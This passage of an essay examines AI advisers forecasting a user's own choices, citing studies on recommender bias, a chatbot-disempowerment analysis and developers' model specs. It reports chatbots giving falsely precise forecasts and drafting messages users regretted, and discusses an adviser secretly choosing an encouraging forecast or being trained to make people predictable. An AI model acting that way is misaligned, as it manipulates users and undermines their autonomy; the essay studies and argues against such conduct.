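Whether it is acceptable to withhold a forecast depends on what people lose without it. Chislett and colleagues contrast two medical models. SPARRA estimates a Scottish patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors consider the score alongside much other information, so a patient without one is unlikely to come to immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and an alert may save the patient's life. They think withholding those alerts would be wrong even with consent, which patients that ill are in no position to give. A forecast about whether someone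 will leave a course is closer to SPARRA, while a forecast that someone will relapse into drug use this week might be closer to the sepsis model.

Requiring consent can also make a model less accurate, because it would be trained only on patients who volunteer to go without scores, and they will probably differ from other patients. Chislett and colleagues therefore think a random hold-out set without individual consent can be defensible where the risk is low, though they warn that it may damage trust. Withholding scores without consent also conflicts with a doctor's duty to be truthful, since a patient may reasonably expect a score if one is available.

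An AI adviser can't do this as quietly, because a student who asks for a forecast will notice if she doesn't get one. The developer could ask users beforehand to accept that a few requests will go unanswered, and randomize only among those who agree. The results might not apply to people who refused, but among those who agreed, users who received forecasts would still be comparable to users who didn't.

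In one respect, a randomised trial is easier to justify in the student's case than in the medical one. Researchers usually defend such trials on the grounds that experts don't know which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues can't use this defence, because they assume that an accurate score helps patients. It does apply to the student, because nobody has established that hearing a forecast of her own choice helps her. At the college with the faulty AI, the students who heard no forecast were better off.

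People may also react to knowing that a forecast exists, which is a harder problem. Many of Naito and Shirado's participants gave up a dollar because of a prediction they hadn't seen, and the dictators whose overseer withheld the prediction gave the least of all. If knowing about the stored forecast raised the share who leave from 40% to 45% among students who don't hear it, the college would measure a gap of 15 points instead of 20. A third group, unaware that the AI had made forecasts about them, would reveal this effect, but the college would have to make those forecasts in secret.

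Students can also tell one another their forecasts, or put the same question to another chatbot, which makes the groups more alike. The college could limit this by randomly assigning whole departments, but it would need more students. The comparison also requires knowing what people did. A college knows which students have left, but a chatbot's developer usually doesn't.

### Ratings that move towards the prediction

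The best evidence that systems in everyday use influence people comes from recommender systems. They predict how much someone will like a film or song, often show her the prediction, and then use the rating she gives to make later predictions. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, published by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues in 2013, reports three laboratory experiments on this loop. Participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved towards the ones the system had shown them. The shift was proportional to the change in the displayed rating and depended on how reliable participants thought the system was.

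Later experiments found the same effect with films, songs and jokes. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) estimated that ratings shift by about 0.35 stars for each star added to or taken from the prediction. So if a viewer would have given a programme three stars and the system predicts four, she gives it 3.35 on average. The record then shows an error of 0.65 stars, although the prediction was a full star too high.

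The experimenters changed the predictions at random, so these results are good evidence of causation. A wish to be agreeable doesn't fully explain them, because in a related experiment with real purchases, adding a star to a song's predicted rating raised the price people were willing to pay by almost 20%, even after they had heard a sample. The researchers also tried seven ways of displaying predicted ratings. Graphics reduced the bias, but no display removed it. Lists of recommended items without ratings produced no detectable bias. However, raising a rating by a third of a star is a much smaller decision than leaving a course.

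In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Kluver and colleagues tested how recommendations affect choices, instead of ratings, by withholding some recommendations on a working website. MovieLens, a non-commercial site run by a university laboratory, recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the system's 750 highest-ranked films into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. It asked users what they expected to think of some films in the first and second groups, and did neither for the third. Over six months, users watched about 3.0% of the films in the first group, 1.4% in the second and 1.2% in the third.

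Drawing attention to a film therefore had a small effect, and recommending it had a much larger one. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's predicted rating. A college could copy the middle group by asking some students whether they expect to leave without giving them a forecast, which would separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of raising the subject. But a recommendation is also a suggestion, so the experiment can't show what a forecast alone would have done. MovieLens could also compare hundreds of films for the same person, which a college can't do because each student makes the decision about only one degree.

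Sometimes researchers can rule out influence without withholding anything, because the outcome came before the forecast. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied forecasts that MovieLens members made of their own ratings for films they said they hadn't seen. In 551 cases the member later rated the film. Members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger models that the researchers trained. (A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rose exactly in line with forecasts, and 0 that there was no such relationship.)

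Members might have given a film four stars because they had said they would. But in 238 other cases, the member had rated the film, typically four years before reporting it as unseen. Forecasts in these cases had a correlation of 0.67 with the earlier ratings, which the forecasts could not have influenced. Some members may have faintly remembered the film, so this isn't pure foresight. The site's predictions and the trained models also did at least as well as the members on these older, popular films. Still, the members' accuracy is hard to explain as mere consistency with their forecasts. A college could run a similar check by testing its AI on students who left or graduated before the AI existed, though this would not show how students respond to hearing a forecast.

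Chen and colleagues also show how a record can become unbalanced. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they expected to give one. The members' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this imbalance. The same problem would arise if a chatbot learned what people did only from users who came back to report it, and its developer might know too little about the missing users to correct for it.

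### Forecasts of everyday speech

If people never hear the forecasts, the forecasts can't have influenced the outcomes. In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 1,000 hours of 14 people's everyday conversations with other people, using smartwatches they wore for seven to ten days. A language model searched the transcripts for habits, such as deflecting a challenge from an authority figure but not from a peer. It then used these habits to predict what kind of remark the person would make next, such as agreement or a question, rather than the exact words.

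One participant wanted to stop holding back ideas from a supervisor. When the supervisor asked whether a plan was missing anything, the system predicted that the participant would approve it without adding to it, and the participant did.

A second language model scored how well each prediction matched the actual remark, from 0 to 1, so an average score is not the share of predictions that were right. The average was 0.60 when the system used the person's own habits, and 0.46 when it used either the current conversation alone or another participant's habits, so the improvement came from knowing about that particular person. For habits that participants said they wanted to change, the average was 0.86. That figure covers only moments when the system had found a relevant habit, which probably made prediction easier, since even the version that used the current conversation alone scored 0.61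 there.

Participants did see descriptions of their habits, and seven of them discussed these in interviews a few months later. Seeing a habit written down seemed to make several of them more aware of it, and sometimes helped them begin to change. Some liked the idea of private reminders from a machine, which one participant said would feel "more like information" than a reproach. Another worried that a system might miss the context in ambiguous situations and undermine their control.

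The interviews can't show that seeing the habits caused any change. There was no comparison group, half the participants weren't interviewed, and participants had chosen habits they already wanted to change. They also saw descriptions of past behaviour, not forecasts of what they were about to say. Because habits recur, researchers could test whether seeing a habit changes it by showing each person a random half of the habits she wants to change, then counting how often the shown and unshown habits come up. If seeing a habit weakens it, forecasts based on that habit will become less accurate, and a developer who looks only at accuracy will mistake the person's improvement for a fault in the system.

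### Conversations about personal decisions

Chatbot developers have far larger records than any of these researchers, but most of these records end when the conversation does. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to search the transcripts for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over their value judgements or personal decisions to Claude. They call this risk *disempowerment potential*.

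Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe cases, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These rates are approximate. The automated ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one.

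Some of these conversations contained forecasts. In one group, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude wrote complete messages, advised when to send them and estimated how likely they were to work. Among conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, one common cause was *false precision*, in which Claude gave specific answers about things it couldn't know, often future events. So people already get overconfident forecasts about their personal lives, although the study doesn't separately count forecasts of the user's own choices.

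The transcripts show what people asked for and what they said they would do, but seldom what they did. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of resulting harm and found evidence that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly one in 5,600. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret a message never return to say so.

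However, a user's regret is weak evidence that Claude caused the action. Someone who regrets sending an angry message that Claude wrote might have written and sent an angry one without it. Counting regrets also misses people who were influenced and are content with the result. Most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed kept believing them. Similarly, Beth may come to be grateful for the forecast that led her to drop out.

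Users' approval is no better a guide. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. People may have liked being agreed with, or may have wanted someone else to decide, and the ratings don't show which. Such conversations also became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know whether the cause was a change in the models, in users' trust or in who chose to leave ratings.

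A developer could learn more by following up with people. The UK AI Security Institute did this in its trial of personal advice, but the trial had no comparison group that received no advice. To measure how a forecast changes a decision, a developer would need to store the forecast, withhold it from some consenting users chosen at random, and ask all the users a few months later what they had done.

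## What an honest and calibrated adviser should say

A developer that had measured all this would still have to decide what its AI should tell the student when she asks whether she will leave.

### Three standards of honesty

A weather forecaster who announces a 60% chance of rain reports what she believed before she spoke, gives a forecast that stays accurate after people hear it, and doesn't mislead anyone about her influence on the weather. An adviser who forecasts the listener's own choice may have to give up one of these to get another.

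An adviser is *sincere* if it announces the probability it held before speaking, which for the student is the undisclosed forecast of 60%. Its forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after she hears it. The adviser is *candid* if it leaves her with no false impression of how the forecast might affect her, or of why it chose that number. (An AI's belief can simply mean the probability its model gives.)

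In the first six rows below, half the students ignore forecasts and the other half respond in the way named.

| Listeners | What the adviser says | Sincere | Right once heard | Candid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual followers | "60%" | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the share who leave doesn't change |
| Gradual contrarians | "60%" | Yes | No, 50% leave | No |
| Gradual contrarians | "About 53%" | No | Yes | No |
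| Abrupt followers | "60%" | Yes | No, 80% leave | No |
| Abrupt followers | "80%" | No | Yes | No |
| Abrupt contrarians | "60%" | Yes | No, 30% leave | No |
| Any group | "60% of similar students left without hearing a forecast, and hearing this may change your chances" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer in the last row meets all three standards because it describes other students, and nothing the student does can make it false. But she can't learn her own current chance from it.

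*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes honesty, which is about what a speaker believes, from truthfulness, which is about being right. It attributes the gap between them to what the speaker has information about and how accurately the speaker understands the world. The gradual contrarians add another source of this gap, because hearing a forecast changes how likely they are to make the choice. An adviser could know everything about them and still say something untrue by announcing 60%.

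The same paper points out that a question to someone who is unsure can be a request for a best guess or for a probability, and that the definition of honesty has to fit the request. "Will I leave?" is also ambiguous because it could be about the student as she was before she asked or as she will be after hearing the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues use self-consistency as their standard of honesty, so for them the honest answer to the gradual contrarians is 53%, not 60%. That is a fair reading of her question, since she wants to know about a future in which she has heard the reply. But if the adviser says only "53%", she will probably think that 53% of students like her were leaving anyway.

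### Choosing a number

An adviser should say whether its forecast assumes that the listener hasn't heard it. A student who knows that she resists when people tell her what she will do may then be able to lower a 60% forecast herself. But warning people about a reaction may produce it. A student who hears that a figure often upsets people may be more likely to get upset. The adviser can reduce that risk by saying where the figure came from, without predicting how she will react.

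If the adviser knows how students respond to forecasts, and only one number would stay true once the student hears it, it should usually give that number. She can then believe it and use it to plan, for instance when deciding about the deposit on her room. But the adviser will seldom know the response well enough, and then it would do better to give the labelled 60% than an unlabelled guess at the number that would stay true.

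The only true forecast can also do harm. Suppose any talk of leaving unsettles students, so that the share who leave after hearing a forecast p is f(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p. If nobody says anything, 60% leave as before. The only self-consistent forecast is 80%, and announcing it makes another 20 in every 100 students leave. An adviser can use accuracy to choose which number to announce, but not to decide whether to announce one. Here the adviser should warn the student that hearing a figure tends to make people leave, and ask whether she still wants one.

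When any of several numbers would come true if announced, the adviser should say so, because choosing one for the student would influence her. It could explain that most students who hear a high figure leave and most who hear a low one stay. But the response function describes only what students do after hearing a single number, so it doesn't cover how they would respond to this explanation. The abrupt followers might act as if they had heard no forecast, or they might follow whichever number comes first. The developer would have to test the explanation as well as the numbers.

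Sometimes no number the adviser could give would be true once people heard it. Boeken and colleagues say this is sometimes called the "prophet's dilemma". The adviser should then decline to give a number and explain why. Perdomo's random forecasts wouldn't help, since each figure would still mislead the abrupt contrarians who heard it. A range such as "somewhere between 30% and 80%" might do better because it covers every share the abrupt contrarians can produce, though it is too wide to help much with a deposit.

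An adviser that declines to give a forecast should say why, because declining without a reason would be a convenient way to dodge hard questions. "Any figure I gave you would be wrong once you heard it" is a definite claim, which the developer should be able to support with data. Real students differ enough that this claim will seldom be true. Much more often, the accurate reason will be "I don't know how hearing a figure would affect you", and the adviser can then still report the records.

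### Giving her more than a number

A conditional forecast, such as the student's chance of passing if she stays, is often more useful to her than a forecast of whether she will stay, because it bears directly on her decision.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead. Suppose that of a hundred similar students, 40 stay and 30 of those pass. The adviser could truthfully report that 75% of those who stayed passed. But if only half of the 60 who left would have passed had they stayed, the pass rate if all hundred had stayed would be 60%, and an undecided student may have more in common with those who left. College records can confirm a conditional forecast only for the option each person took. To compare her options, the student also needs the forecast to be right about the option people didn't take, which Boeken and colleagues treat as a separate kind of correctness. Hearing "75%" may also change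 how hard she works, so a conditional forecast can influence its own outcome.

She asked "Will I leave?", and an adviser that always replaced that question with a more instructive one would be irritating and a little condescending. It should answer her question and add the conditional forecast.

Giving reasons for a forecast helps because the student can compare them with her own life. If most of the students who left had run out of money and she has just won a bursary, the 60% overstates her chance of leaving. Without the reasons, she can't tell what the forecast has left out. Lange wants people to treat an AI's output as one reason among their own, which is much easier when the AI explains its output. But the reasons an AI lists may not be the ones that produced its forecast, and an adviser can strongly influence someone by choosing which reasons to mention.

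The adviser should also invite her to write down her own estimate before it gives the figure. The *Golden Balls* experiment suggests that this would protect her from a bad forecast but make her slower to learn from a good one. The adviser need not insist, because a student who has spent a month thinking about leaving already has a view, and making her state it before she gets an answer would feel like a test.

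### Training the adviser

Developers should not train an adviser on outcomes that its forecasts can change, since that can reward it for making people predictable. Taken strictly, this rule conflicts with the advice to prefer a self-consistent number, meaning one that stays accurate after the person hears it. Finding that number requires data on how people respond to forecasts, which the rule would exclude from training.

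The conflict disappears if developers use those outcomes to measure how people respond to forecasts, but never to reward the system that chooses which forecast to announce. The design that Bengio and colleagues proposed keeps measurement separate from reward, and randomly withholding forecasts can supply part of the data. This is slower and more expensive than training on everything, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

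Rewards other than accuracy can also cause trouble. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the product that doesn't benefit the user. That is a better aim, but if developers measured benefit by how many students stay, or by how pleased students say they are, the AI could learn to give whatever forecast raised that measure.

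### Whether it may pick the better forecast

Among the abrupt followers, forecasts of 30% and 80% would both come true. If the adviser has good reason to think most of these students would be better off finishing, may it announce 30%?

A paternalist would choose the forecast with which only 30 students in every hundred leave instead of 80, since it is also accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues would ideally like such a system not to take its influence into account at all, but they say that if it does, it should choose good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones. Perdomo calls the power of social predictions to change things "a feature, not a bug", because the point of predicting disease or poverty is to reduce it.

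The paternalist can also argue that the alternatives to announcing 30% are not obviously more respectful. If the adviser picks the forecast with the better Brier score, it will announce 80%. If it tosses a coin to choose between the two forecasts, an average of 55% will leave, and if it says nothing, 60% will. An adviser that announces 30% resembles a tutor who tells a wavering student "I think you'll get through this", partly because it will help, and few people would call that tutor a liar.

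But a student can recognise the tutor's words as encouragement, whereas she will take "30%" as a measurement and reasonably conclude that most students like her stay. The adviser would be giving her a false belief even though the number is accurate, because most of these students leave if nobody gives them a forecast.

The adviser may also be wrong about what is good for her. Of every 100 students, 50 are abrupt followers, and 30 of those would have left without a forecast. Announcing a forecast of 30% keeps all 30 on the course. If a third of them would have been better off leaving, the adviser has helped 20 people and harmed 10, without knowing which are which. The 10 can't protect themselves, because they don't know the adviser chose the number for its effect. A college would have a further reason to judge that staying is best, since it collects another year's fees from everyone who stays.

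The policy also works less well once people find out about it. Suppose half of the abrupt followers learn that the adviser prefers encouraging numbers and start ignoring its forecasts. Only a quarter of all students now follow forecasts, and when the adviser announces 30%, 45% leave. The forecast that was meant to be both kind and true is now 15 points too low. Oesterheld and colleagues think that any motive besides honest prediction is undesirable in a forecaster, even if its forecasts remain roughly accurate. Their example is a forecaster that prefers forecasts that make the outcome more certain. Wanting students to graduate is kinder, but a student would still have to work out what the adviser wanted before she could interpret its number.

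These are good objections to choosing in secret, but they don't show that an adviser can avoid affecting what students do. If it refuses to answer, twice as many students leave as when it tells them 30%, and some may take the refusal as bad news. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, makes the related point that refusing to discuss a controversial topic "is itself a form of agenda". Someone who defends neutrality has to accept that silence will leave some students worse off than a well-chosen number would have.

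Still, affecting a listener is different from choosing words for an effect she can't see. It seems best to let the student supply the aim. If she wants to finish, the adviser can explain that expectations seem to matter, that most students who hear a low figure stay, and that she might plan on being one of them. This would favour the 30% figure, but openly and for her own purpose. If she is undecided, the adviser should not pick a figure, because it has no aim of hers to serve. If it thinks she ought to stay, it can say so as advice, which she can argue with, unlike a forecast chosen to keep her on the course.

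Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, covers a similar case. A patient with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing the odds that a treatment will work, so Claude may need to gently find out what they want to know.

Being open can harm some people. If the explanation leads abrupt followers to act as though they had heard nothing, 60 in every hundred leave instead of 30, and some of those extra 30 will regret it. Help with money or coursework would lower the number, but perhaps not to 30. For most decisions about someone's own life, openness still seems justified, because otherwise any number the adviser gives might be a nudge. One exception is a man in recovery who asks whether he will relapse this week. The adviser can safely assume that he hopes not to, so it could lead with the lower of two true figures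 without first asking about his aims, provided that it explained the choice if he asked.

### Whether the caveats bury the warning

A student who badly needs to hear that she is at risk may not get much from a forecast that comes with a long explanation of how her reaction could change the outcome. People already find unwelcome predictions less convincing than welcome ones, and a caveat gives them another excuse to ignore the figure. Asha went to see her tutor because "60%" alarmed her, and she might not have gone if the figure had come with three paragraphs of qualifications.

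That is a good argument for fewer caveats. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. In the example of the room deposit, the student stands to gain or lose £300, so she should pay only if her chance of leaving is below 50%. If hearing the forecast lowers that chance from 60% to 53%, she still shouldn't pay, so the adviser could leave the caveat out for this decision. If it lowers her chance to 35%, as it did for the students who got scared and sought help, the caveat matters more to her than the number, because paying would gain her £90 on average instead of losing her £60.

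Urgency also affects whether a forecast needs a note about its effect on the listener. "You will probably miss Friday's bursary deadline unless you start tonight" doesn't need one, because the listener can see that it is meant to get her to start.

A short caveat, such as "I don't know how hearing this will affect you," may also help. Lange observes that AI systems don't show the hesitation and self-doubt that help people notice when a human expert doesn't know enough to judge, and the caveat supplies a little of that hesitation. Nobody has tested whether it would make listeners more careful with a forecast about themselves.

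### What developers publish

Both companies' documents cover calibration, manipulation and autonomy. What they say on those subjects does not mention forecasts of the user's own choices.

| Subject | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has" | Unless someone asks for figures, the model "should avoid quantifying its uncertainty" |
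| Manipulation | Rules out "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency" | Rules out attempts to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own" |
| Autonomy | Users have a "right to reach their own conclusions" | The model should act "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions" |

OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update added principles for users under 18, and an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes on those updates don't mention forecasts of the user's choices either. OpenAI describes the *Model Spec* as a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way.

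OpenAI comes closest to addressing this when it lists "how the user might act upon the provided information" among the things a model may be unsure about. But that treats the user's reaction only as an unknown, when it could also make the information false. The document also gives sample replies to a user who asks whether his girlfriend will forgive him and to one who asks whether to leave a partner. The first reply is that the model can't predict how she will respond, and the second is that only the user can decide. There is no sample reply to "Will I leave him?", which falls between the two because it calls for a prediction about the user's own decision.

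Anthropic's rule on calibration similarly leaves unclear whether Claude should convey the belief it held before speaking or the one it would hold afterwards. Its rules on deception are more helpful, because they let Claude answer within a framework if the context makes the assumption clear. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot. By the same reasoning, Claude could honestly tell the student "60%" if she already understood that the forecast assumed she hadn't heard it. She almost certainly doesn't, so Claude would have to tell her.

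OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and declining to answer above any wrong answer. This supports declining to give a number when none would be true. But the ranking depends on an answer being right or wrong before the model gives it. If students follow a forecast more closely when it is stated confidently, hedging could change which numbers are right.

Both documents suggest that an AI should not choose between 30% and 80% in secret. Anthropic says that "technically true statements" and selective emphasis can be deceptive, and that if Claude expects a person to be upset on learning how it tried to influence them, this is a sign that Claude may be manipulating them. OpenAI counts deliberately withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding as lying, and knowing that 80% would have been just as true would surely change it. OpenAI also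 asks models to account for the possible side effects of their advice, which could easily include the effect of a forecast. Anthropic does want Claude to care about a user's long-term flourishing, as a paternalist would, but without being paternalistic or dishonest.

The documents differ more over what a college could make its own chatbot do. Under OpenAI's rules, a developer's explicit instructions can override the default against lying, although the company's usage policies may forbid misleading people. Anthropic doesn't let businesses that build on Claude use it to give users false information that could deceive them. Neither rule directly covers a college that asks its chatbot for the more encouraging of two true forecasts.

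### An answer for the student

Suppose the adviser has invited the student to make her own estimate, and she has put her chance of leaving at 40%. It has good records of students who heard no forecast, but no data on how students respond to one. It could answer:

> You said 40%, and you may be counting things I don't know about. Among students with grades, attendance and money worries like yours who weren't given a forecast, about 60% left. I don't know how hearing that will affect you, so your own chance may now be different. Most of those who left had run out of money, so your bursary application is worth chasing. Three quarters of those who stayed passed, though some were probably in a stronger position than you. None of this settles whether you should leave. If you want to finish, I can help with the bursary form, and if you aren't sure, we can talk through both options.

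The adviser mentions her 40% first so that she can think about why the two figures differ. She may have made up with a friend on the course, or she may be too hopeful, and the adviser can't tell which.

The adviser states the 60% early and in plain words so that she doesn't miss the warning. The figure describes students who heard no forecast, so the adviser can give it sincerely, and it stays true whatever she does next.

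The answer is candid because the adviser admits that it doesn't know how the figure will affect her. It doesn't suggest that the figure will discourage her or spur her on, since either suggestion might influence her. If the college had tested the forecast and found a single self-consistent figure of 53%, the adviser could give that as the share of students who leave after hearing it, and keep the 60% for comparison. It would need to check that students still responded in the same way to the longer sentence with both figures.

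The remark about money gives her a reason she can check against her own circumstances and something she can do about it. It is accurate only if the records include people's reasons for leaving. If they don't, the adviser should leave the sentence out rather than guess.

The pass rate is a conditional forecast that helps her judge what might happen if she stays. The adviser qualifies it because the students who stayed were not a random sample, and without that qualification the 75% would sound like her own chance of passing.

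The adviser then tells the student that none of this settles what is right for her. She could easily hear "60% left" as permission to leave, or as a sign that people like her belong somewhere else, but the records only cover what other students did, not whether they were glad of it.

The offer at the end depends on what she wants. Offering only to help with the form would assume that she ought to stay, while offering only to talk would be a poor response to someone who had already decided to finish and had a deadline on Friday.
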